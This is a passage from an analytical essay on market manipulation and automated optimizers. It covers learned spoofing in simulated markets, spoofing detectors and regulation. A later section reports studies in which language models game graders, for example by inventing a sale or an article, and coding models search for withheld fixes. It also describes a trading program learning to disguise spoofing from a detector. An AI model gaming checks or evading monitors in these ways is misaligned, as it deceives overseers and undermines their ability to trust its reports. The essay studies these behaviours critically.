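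The trick also depends on permanent price changes. In real markets, price changes partly reverse after a large order, and Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest testing this next.

### A trader that learned to spoof

The most direct test is in *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), where a program trades in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders. A thousand of them trade on private estimates of the stock's value, and the other ten are fast traders who predict the next price change from the order book.

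Byrd first added a hand-coded spoofer. It buys shares, places buy orders just below the best price, waits for others to bid the price up, sells, and cancels its orders. Over 1,160 simulated days with different settings, the ten book readers lost money and the other thousand traders did slightly better. Byrd suggests that the book readers had been exploiting the others and could no longer do so.

Spoofing therefore works only against traders who learn from the order book, and such traders exist in real markets. According to Cartea and colleagues, the Dutch regulator AFM surveyed algorithmic trading firms and found that their programs use between 100 and 1,000 inputs, with order book imbalance among the most important.

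Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with Q-learning programs rewarded for profit. He trained each one for ten simulated days and tested it for another ten. One version could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. A second could also place resting buy orders, cancel them, and move them when the price changed. The second version learned to spoof without being told to.

To discourage this, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from a trader's last 20 order messages. The network gives a score between 0 and 1, and it made 37 mistakes on about 520,000 unseen sequences. He used the score either to reduce the reward for a profitable trade when the score was high, or to make the program less likely to choose an action that would raise the score.

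| Program | Average daily profit | Detector's score | Combined daily result of the ten book readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not rest or cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$14,000 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$7.0 million |
| Score reduces the reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$786,000 |
| Score steers the choice of action | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$768,000 |

Byrd reports the average result per trader, and the last column gives the total for all ten. By the same arithmetic, the unrestricted program gained less than 1 percent of what the book readers lost. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand ordinary traders, who happened to be on the other side of the misled trades.

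The restricted program shows that a learning trader can make money even when it can't spoof. In its test runs it lost money on only 5 percent of days. But a real market maker couldn't accept the same restriction, because it has to be able to cancel its orders to avoid being sniped.

The actions available to the program made spoofing easier to discover. Byrd had built his hand-written policies from the same actions, including the one his spoofer used to cancel buy orders and place them again near the new price. The program also received a signal when the market had moved away from its orders. Given these actions and this signal, it only had to discover the sequence. Spoofing was about 150 times as profitable as the restricted strategy, so a program that tried everything was likely to find it.

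### Did the detector stop the spoofing?

Byrd concludes that the two guided programs kept 30 to 40 percent of the spoofers' profits without learning to spoof. These percentages are based on the unrestricted program's profit with orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares, the unrestricted program made $120,997 a day, and the guided programs made less than a fifth of that.

The larger problem is that the same detector is used both to prevent spoofing and to measure whether that worked. Byrd counts a program as spoofing when the detector gives it a high score, and the detector learned what spoofing looks like from his own hand-written spoofer. A program that misled the traders who read the order book in some other way would get a low score.

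The losses in the table leave that possibility open. The ten book readers lost about 55 times as much in a market with a guided program as in one with the restricted program. An innocent explanation is that patient buy orders are a good strategy and that large honest orders also move prices, as Fabre and Challet found at Coinbase. The published averages can't show which explanation is right. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can stop only behaviour the detector recognises.

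According to Byrd, Wang and Wellman (2020) trained a spoofing program and a detector against each other, and the spoofer learned to disguise its orders as market making. A firm that trains a trading program against a fixed detector gives the program a similar incentive, although the firm may not intend to evade detection.

### What the simulated markets leave out

None of these programs traded in a live market. Cartea and his co-authors used real Nasdaq records, but only to estimate how often orders would trade.

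In all of these simulations, the victims fail to adapt. Byrd's book readers each lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a day to the unrestricted program and keep trading the same way. Real firms would change their programs or stop. García Arenas acknowledges that the chances of trading in the model could change as other traders adapt, and that the result might or might not stabilize. Adaptation needn't end spoofing, however. García Arenas cites theoretical work by Williams and Skrzypacz in which spoofing persists even though other traders know it happens.

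The programs of Cartea, Tsaknaki and Byrd also faced no fines, and no broker closed their accounts. A firm could include an expected fine in the reward, and a large enough fine stopped the spoofing in the earlier model of the Intel spoofer. But the firm would have to recognise spoofing before it could penalise the program for it, so the problem with the detector applies here too.

Whether a program can learn to spoof also depends on how the firm trains it. A program that learns by trial in a live market loses money on many bad trades, so Cartea and his co-authors expect firms to do most of the training offline. If the firm replays recorded prices, nobody in the recording can react to a false order, so the program gets no reward for placing one. It can learn to spoof only if the market it trains in responds to its orders, as Byrd's does, or if the firm has estimated how real traders respond,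 as Cartea and his co-authors did. More realistic simulators are therefore better for training both honest trading and spoofing.

### What regulators have said

In 2021, the OECD raised the possibility that programs could learn to manipulate markets, and the AFM did so in 2023. EU rules require firms to test their trading algorithms so that they don't behave in unintended ways or disrupt trading. In the United States, FINRA requires people who develop trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which makes them subject to its rules and the SEC's.

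A test, like training, can miss spoofing if the simulated traders don't read the order book, because a spoofing program will then look like one that merely places and cancels a lot of orders. Byrd recommends that regulators encourage or require firms to use several detectors at once, and that firms use simulations to see how other traders might react. García Arenas suggests that regulators monitor how strongly the chance of trading depends on the balance of buy and sell orders in the book on different exchanges, which would show them where a program has most to gain from manipulation. But a program could place the false order on one exchange and trade on another.

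It is also unclear whether a firm breaks the law if its program learns to spoof by accident. The CFTC's guidance says that reckless trading is not spoofing, and Byrd infers that inadvertent spoofing by a learning program may not currently be a violation.

Even without a programmer's testimony, prosecutors could examine the program. A Q-learning program contains an estimate of what each situation is worth. García Arenas's method for telling spoofing from other manipulation compares the expected profit if the large order trades with the expected profit if it doesn't. If the program's estimated profit is higher when its own large order doesn't trade, that is close to the legal meaning of an intent to cancel. To make this comparison, a regulator would have to get the program and its objective from the firm.

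## Are these exploits evidence about automated optimizers?

An automated optimizer is a program that searches for the actions that score highest on an objective, such as profit. Some researchers think that markets offer an early look at how such programs will respond to the rules people write for them. Whether they are right depends partly on whether people or programs found the exploits. The table lists strategies from the earlier sections, how each one came about, and what stopped it.

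| Strategy | Rule it used | Who found it, and how | Did the rule's makers know? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sniping | Continuous matching | Trading firms, by human insight | Yes, and exchanges sell faster access | Nothing so far |
| Rebate capture | Maker-taker fees | Trading firms, by human insight | Yes, exchanges wanted the resting orders | Nothing so far |
| Sub-penny orders at UBS | Price-time priority | UBS designed them and pitched them to fast firms | UBS did, but the SEC did not | An SEC inspection, 2011 |
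| Hide Not Slide | Ban on locked markets | A high-frequency firm asked Direct Edge for it | Direct Edge did, but its SEC filings left it out | The SEC approved a full description in 2014, and similar orders remain |
| Latour's faulty sweep orders | Exception to the trade-through rule | Nobody, since most came from a programming error | No | FINRA's questions, 2012 |
| Hidden orders with a visible decoy | Rebates for resting orders | Behruz Afshar, after hidden orders cost him a fee | No | The exchange changed its fees, 2013 |
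| Trading with oneself | Rebates and free trading | Suyun Gu, by human insight | No | Frozen accounts and an SEC lawsuit, 2021 |
| Sarao's layering | Public order book and free cancellation | Navinder Sarao, who ordered the software | Yes, spoofing was an old tactic | His arrest, 2015 |
| Small orders that move the national best price | National best price | Mingran Wang, by human insight | Yes, the SEC described a similar trick in 2010 | Prosecution, 2026 |
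| Spoofing by a learning program | Public order book | The program, by automated search | Yes, the experimenter was looking for it | Nothing, as it happened only in a simulation |

Software carried out many of these strategies, but a program found only the last one, in Byrd's simulated market.

### People had the ideas

The best evidence on how trading firms developed their strategies is *How algorithms interact* (MacKenzie, 2019). MacKenzie, a sociologist, drew on 185 interviews he held with high-frequency traders and others in automated trading between 2010 and early 2016. He was surprised by how little the programs' designers used artificial intelligence to predict prices, calling its use "rather limited."

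Programs that had to reach the front of a queue mostly used simple, very fast calculations. One added up the shares waiting on each side of the book, giving orders less weight the further they were from the best price. Another used movements in stock-index futures to predict movements in stocks, as in the races between Chicago and New Jersey. Slower programs used more elaborate methods, but the patterns they relied on were often barely statistically significant, and machine learning had trouble with the noise. People also wrote the defences by hand. One interviewee had programmed his firm's software to give a single big order less weight than several small ones of the same total size, because the big order was more likely to be fake.

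Other exploits didn't exist until somebody asked for them. A program that tries actions and counts rewards can use only the actions an exchange already offers, so it could not have found Hide Not Slide in 2008. MacKenzie describes similar bargaining in currency markets, where small, fast firms made money by trading against the slower programs of the big banks. The banks persuaded many trading venues to give their programs a "last look," a window of up to a second in which to refuse a trade. A former high-frequency trader also told him that it helped to know whom to call at an exchange when one firm's traffic was delaying another's orders. These advantages came from market power and personal contacts, so they are weak evidence of what a search program would find.

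Traders also disagree about which strategies are exploits. In Chicago's trading pits, a successful spoofer could be admired the way poker players admire a good bluffer. *Spoofing* (MacKenzie, 2022) explains how new technology, politics after the financial crisis and the use of criminal law turned this valued skill into a crime. PERC's review of MacKenzie's book *Trading at the Speed of Light* reports a dispute about sniping. Firms that leave orders resting in the book say they make trading easier for everyone, and they accuse the firms that hit those orders of exploitation. Some of the accused firms reply that they make prices more accurate.

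### What the table leaves out

The table contains only strategies that somebody caught or published. In 2014 a trader in Chicago told MacKenzie that most new orders in the futures market were fake, but none of MacKenzie's interviewees admitted to writing a spoofing program.

One firm accused a mainstream high-frequency firm of spoofing. It had noticed a trader repeatedly increasing the size of an order at the best price on CME, where an enlarged order goes to the back of the queue. An honest trader would normally avoid losing their place, but a spoofer would welcome it because the order becomes less likely to trade. No authority had ruled on the accusation when MacKenzie wrote.

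The evidence is probably least complete for strategies that programs find themselves. If a program learned to spoof without instructions, prosecutors would have no emails or testimony to prove intent, so the lack of prosecutions over learned strategies is weak evidence that firms aren't using any.

MacKenzie's interviews are also at least ten years old. CBS Wire, Copenhagen Business School's newspaper, reports that since the mid-2010s a growing number of firms have supplemented or replaced their hand-written algorithms with programs that develop strategies from market data. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes the same change in announcing a book by the sociologist Christian Borch, based on more than a decade of fieldwork. Borch's earlier study, *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (2022), drew on 213 interviews and found that firms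 using certain kinds of machine learning had little insight into how or why their systems produced particular trading rules.

A firm that can't explain its trading rules may also be unable to tell whether the rules forecast prices or manipulate them. Wellman said in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) that academics didn't know how much manipulation firms had automated. The newer accounts show that learned strategies are common, but they don't measure how many of them exploit a rule.

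### A firm that keeps what pays

A trading firm can find an exploit by trial and reward even if people write all its software. It tries a strategy on a small scale, measures the profit, and then expands, changes or drops the strategy. Mosaic tested the disputed Eurex tactic this way. A firm can keep using a strategy without anyone there knowing why it works. One of MacKenzie's interviewees warned that people can be honestly mistaken about what their algorithms are doing.

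Two programming errors show how this can happen. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes when its system unexpectedly activated some old algorithms, according to CBS Wire. Latour's error, which won the firm trades and rebates it shouldn't have had, lasted 15 months. Knight's error ended sooner mostly because nobody could have missed such a large loss. But firms also look much harder for the cause of a loss than of a small, steady profit, so a harmful error that makes money is likely to last longer than one that loses money.

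Competition between firms is a second filter. A firm that does worse than its rivals has to copy them, find something better or leave the market. In the sniping model, this pressure leads each firm to buy a faster link, though all of them would be better off if none did.

Traders also keep looking for exploits after regulators act. One trader told MacKenzie that fake orders fell sharply in the three weeks after the first criminal charge for spoofing, in October 2014, but that some traders had switched to another kind of order they still meant to cancel. Traders used these orders to learn how many of the other orders in the book were real. The orders were harder to detect and prosecute because they didn't lead to an immediate profit. This is one person's account, but it matches what happened in Europe, where limits on dark pools were followed by growth in very short auctions that hide orders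 almost as well.

People still choose which strategies a firm tries, and they can reject one because it is illegal or would embarrass them. A firm therefore searches a much smaller set of strategies than a program that will try any permitted action.

### When an AI system games its objective

Specification gaming happens when an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Many researchers also call it reward hacking, especially when it happens during training.

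*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading language models in eight situations where cheating would raise their score. In one, the model had to record a company's sales on the last day of the quarter, but the valid sales fell short of the quota. Some models met the quota by recording a sale that didn't count, such as one made by a colleague. In another, a model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model could see that the scoring program checked only the format of its answers, so it invented an article and summarized that.

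Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the eight situations. They also compared a model with a version of it that had additional reinforcement learning, in four such pairs. The version with more reinforcement learning cheated 32 to 170 percent more often. Some of that increase may reflect greater skill, because the earlier models had more trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

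Coding models are the best-known case. Their developers often train them on real software bugs and reward them when a fix passes hidden tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models 20 hard problems from three large software projects, after removing the official fixes and cutting off internet access. Nearly all the models searched for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched parts of the computer unrelated to the project.

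The experiment can't show how often models cheat in ordinary work, because Gui chose problems likely to provoke cheating, and looking through a project's history is sometimes normal. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer was accessible, and that it isn't a sign of intelligence.

Spoofing spread in a similar way. Traders who had seen it work in the pits brought it to electronic markets, and traders at JPMorgan taught it to colleagues. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how cheating passes from one coding agent to another.

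### Which exploits fit the definition

Specification gaming requires somebody who sets an objective and scores the results, and exchange rebates closely fit that description. An exchange wants investors to be able to trade easily, but it can't measure that directly, so it pays for each resting order that trades. Gu collected the payment by making 11,430 trades with himself, which helped no investor and so resemble the invalid sale.

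Sniping fits the analogy less closely, because no exchange pays traders to hit stale orders and a sniping program does exactly what its owner wants. Only its effect on the market is unintended. The AI equivalent would be a system that meets its developer's objective while harming people outside the company.

Hide Not Slide is the worst match for specification gaming, because the exchange built it on purpose for a customer. The two would be similar only if an AI system persuaded the people who score it to add a rule in its favour.

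A mathematical result suggests that such gaps are hard to avoid. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of tests for coding models, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and co-authors that almost no proxy is unhackable. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the real goal, such as the number of resting orders that trade. It is hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy while making the real goal worse. The proof concerns what is possible, so it applies to exchange fees as much as to AI training. It doesn't show that anyone will find the harmful behaviour or profit from it. Gu's scheme, for example, was profitable only because he found a broker that didn't pass on the taker fee.

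### A searcher without intent

People and programs differ most clearly under the law, because US manipulation law generally requires proof that someone meant to manipulate the market. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes experiments that show why this requirement is a problem. Rauterberg, a law professor, worked on them with Wellman and two other colleagues.

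In a simulated market, researchers gave trading programs a contract whose value depended on the average price of all trades, weighted by the number of shares in each. The programs' only objective was profit. They learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the average, because they gained more on the contract than they lost on the trades. Two different learning methods both led to this result.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a firm has agreed to sell 100,000 shares at the day's average price, and 50,000 shares trade that day. The firm itself buys 10,000 of them for five cents more than they are worth, which costs it $500. Its purchases raise the average by one cent, so it gets $1,000 more on the contract and comes out $500 ahead. If the firm buys q shares at p above their value, out of V shares traded that day, and its contract covers C shares, its profit is

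C × (q × p / V) − q × p,

which is positive whenever C is larger than V. If its purchases also push up the prices of other people's trades, it can profit with a smaller contract.

A person who did this deliberately would plausibly be breaking the law. But the program's owner asked only for profit, so it is hard to say who intended to manipulate anything. Joe Hall makes the same point in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026). The doctrine assumes an actor who wants to mislead the market, and AI systems that act on their own undermine that assumption.

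The manipulation may also go unreported. In the simulation, the other traders gained overall because the program overpaid them. The losers were people whose contracts used the same average, and they might not trade in that market at all. Gu's scheme was similar, since the wholesalers that paid his fees did not set the rebates.

Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in December 2023 that would have made people who deploy AI systems liable for what those systems do, even without intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Rauterberg describes this as close to a negligence standard. Congress didn't pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025.

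Latour's case shows that regulators don't always need to prove intent. The SEC could penalize the firm for mere errors because the conditions for a sweep order are specific, and whether an order meets them doesn't depend on what its sender intended. Such a test is much harder to write for spoofing. Learning programs are therefore a bigger problem for the rules against manipulation than for the rules about how orders must work.

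### Faster searchers that cannot be sued

Regulators were slow to act even against people. UBS offered PrimaryPegPlus for nine months before withdrawing it. Direct Edge introduced Hide Not Slide more than five years before the SEC approved a full description of it. Sarao was ordering changes to his software almost six years before his arrest. Programs can try far more variations than a person can, so they could find new exploits while regulators were still responding to old ones.

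How much faster automated optimizers would be than people at finding exploits depends on where they search. A trading program needs either costly trials in a live market or a realistic simulation, while a coding model can attempt the same problem thousands of times at little cost. People can also be quick. Gu opened his first account the day after the hearing that gave him the idea.

Fear of prison seems to have changed traders' behaviour in 2014, but nobody can sue or jail a program, and a program responds to a penalty only if someone builds it into the objective or the training. Instructions help somewhat. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to exploit a particular weakness, or let them give up on a task, the models cheated substantially less but didn't stop. The threat of punishment has also only partly deterred people, as Wang's thousands of spoofs show.

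The owner of a trading program can still be sued, and a firm that expects to pay for what its program does has a reason to check it. The legal problem is narrower for trading programs than for AI systems whose developer, operator and user are three different parties, because a trading program has an identifiable owner.

Changing the market's design works against exploits no matter who or what finds them. The $95 profit on 1,000 stale shares is the same whether a person, a hand-written program or a learning program takes it. Batch auctions would reduce it for all of them, and PHLX ended the Afshar scheme by changing its fees, without having to prove intent. The size of an exploit's profit is also a better guide to what programs will find than who found it first, because a program rewarded for profit will tend to move towards the most profitable exploit it can reach.

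### What Wellman and others concluded

Wellman has made the comparison with AI most directly. In Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, a talk at a colloquium on making AI safe, he described four levels of behaviour for a program that looks for price differences:

1. It searches for differences that already exist.
2. It moves prices to make the differences larger, for example by spoofing.
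3. It creates new differences, for example by inventing new securities or deliberately splitting a market.
4. It maliciously subverts markets.

Sniping belongs to the first level and spoofing to the second. Getting an exchange to build a new order type is closest to the third, and in the known cases people did it by negotiating. The talk left open whether programs could learn manipulation automatically. The experiments with spoofing and average prices have since shown that they can in simulated markets, which puts learned behaviour at the second level.

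Wellman and Uday Rajan developed the argument in an essay on the ethics of trading programs. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge report in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* that the two think finance can teach broader lessons about regulating and controlling AI, because the line between clever trading and manipulation was already hard to draw for people. Boddington and colleagues add that it is unclear what would "even count as intentional" in a program, and caution that the essay takes the existing financial system for granted, so anyone applying its lessons elsewhere has to consider what that system is for. In Kumar's article, Wellman said he hoped experience with today's trading programs would help people deal with much more capable systems later.

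He expects manipulation to come from people as well as from programs acting without instructions. In *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, he says that manipulation is already very common and that people who do it on purpose will use the latest tools. Such a case would combine a person's intent with a method found by a program. Prosecutors could rely on the person's emails, as they did with Sarao, but the emails might contain only a request for profit.

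Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, examines whether AI traders that interact with one another might collude or manipulate prices. Goldstein warns that what economists have learned from people may not apply to markets full of AI traders, because AI traders appear to have a different kind of intelligence. The two programs in the simulated Cisco market, which learned to coordinate without communicating, provide limited support for this concern. The table contains no example of an exploit that arose from programs adapting to each other, and nearly every exploit in it began with one person, one firm or one agreement.
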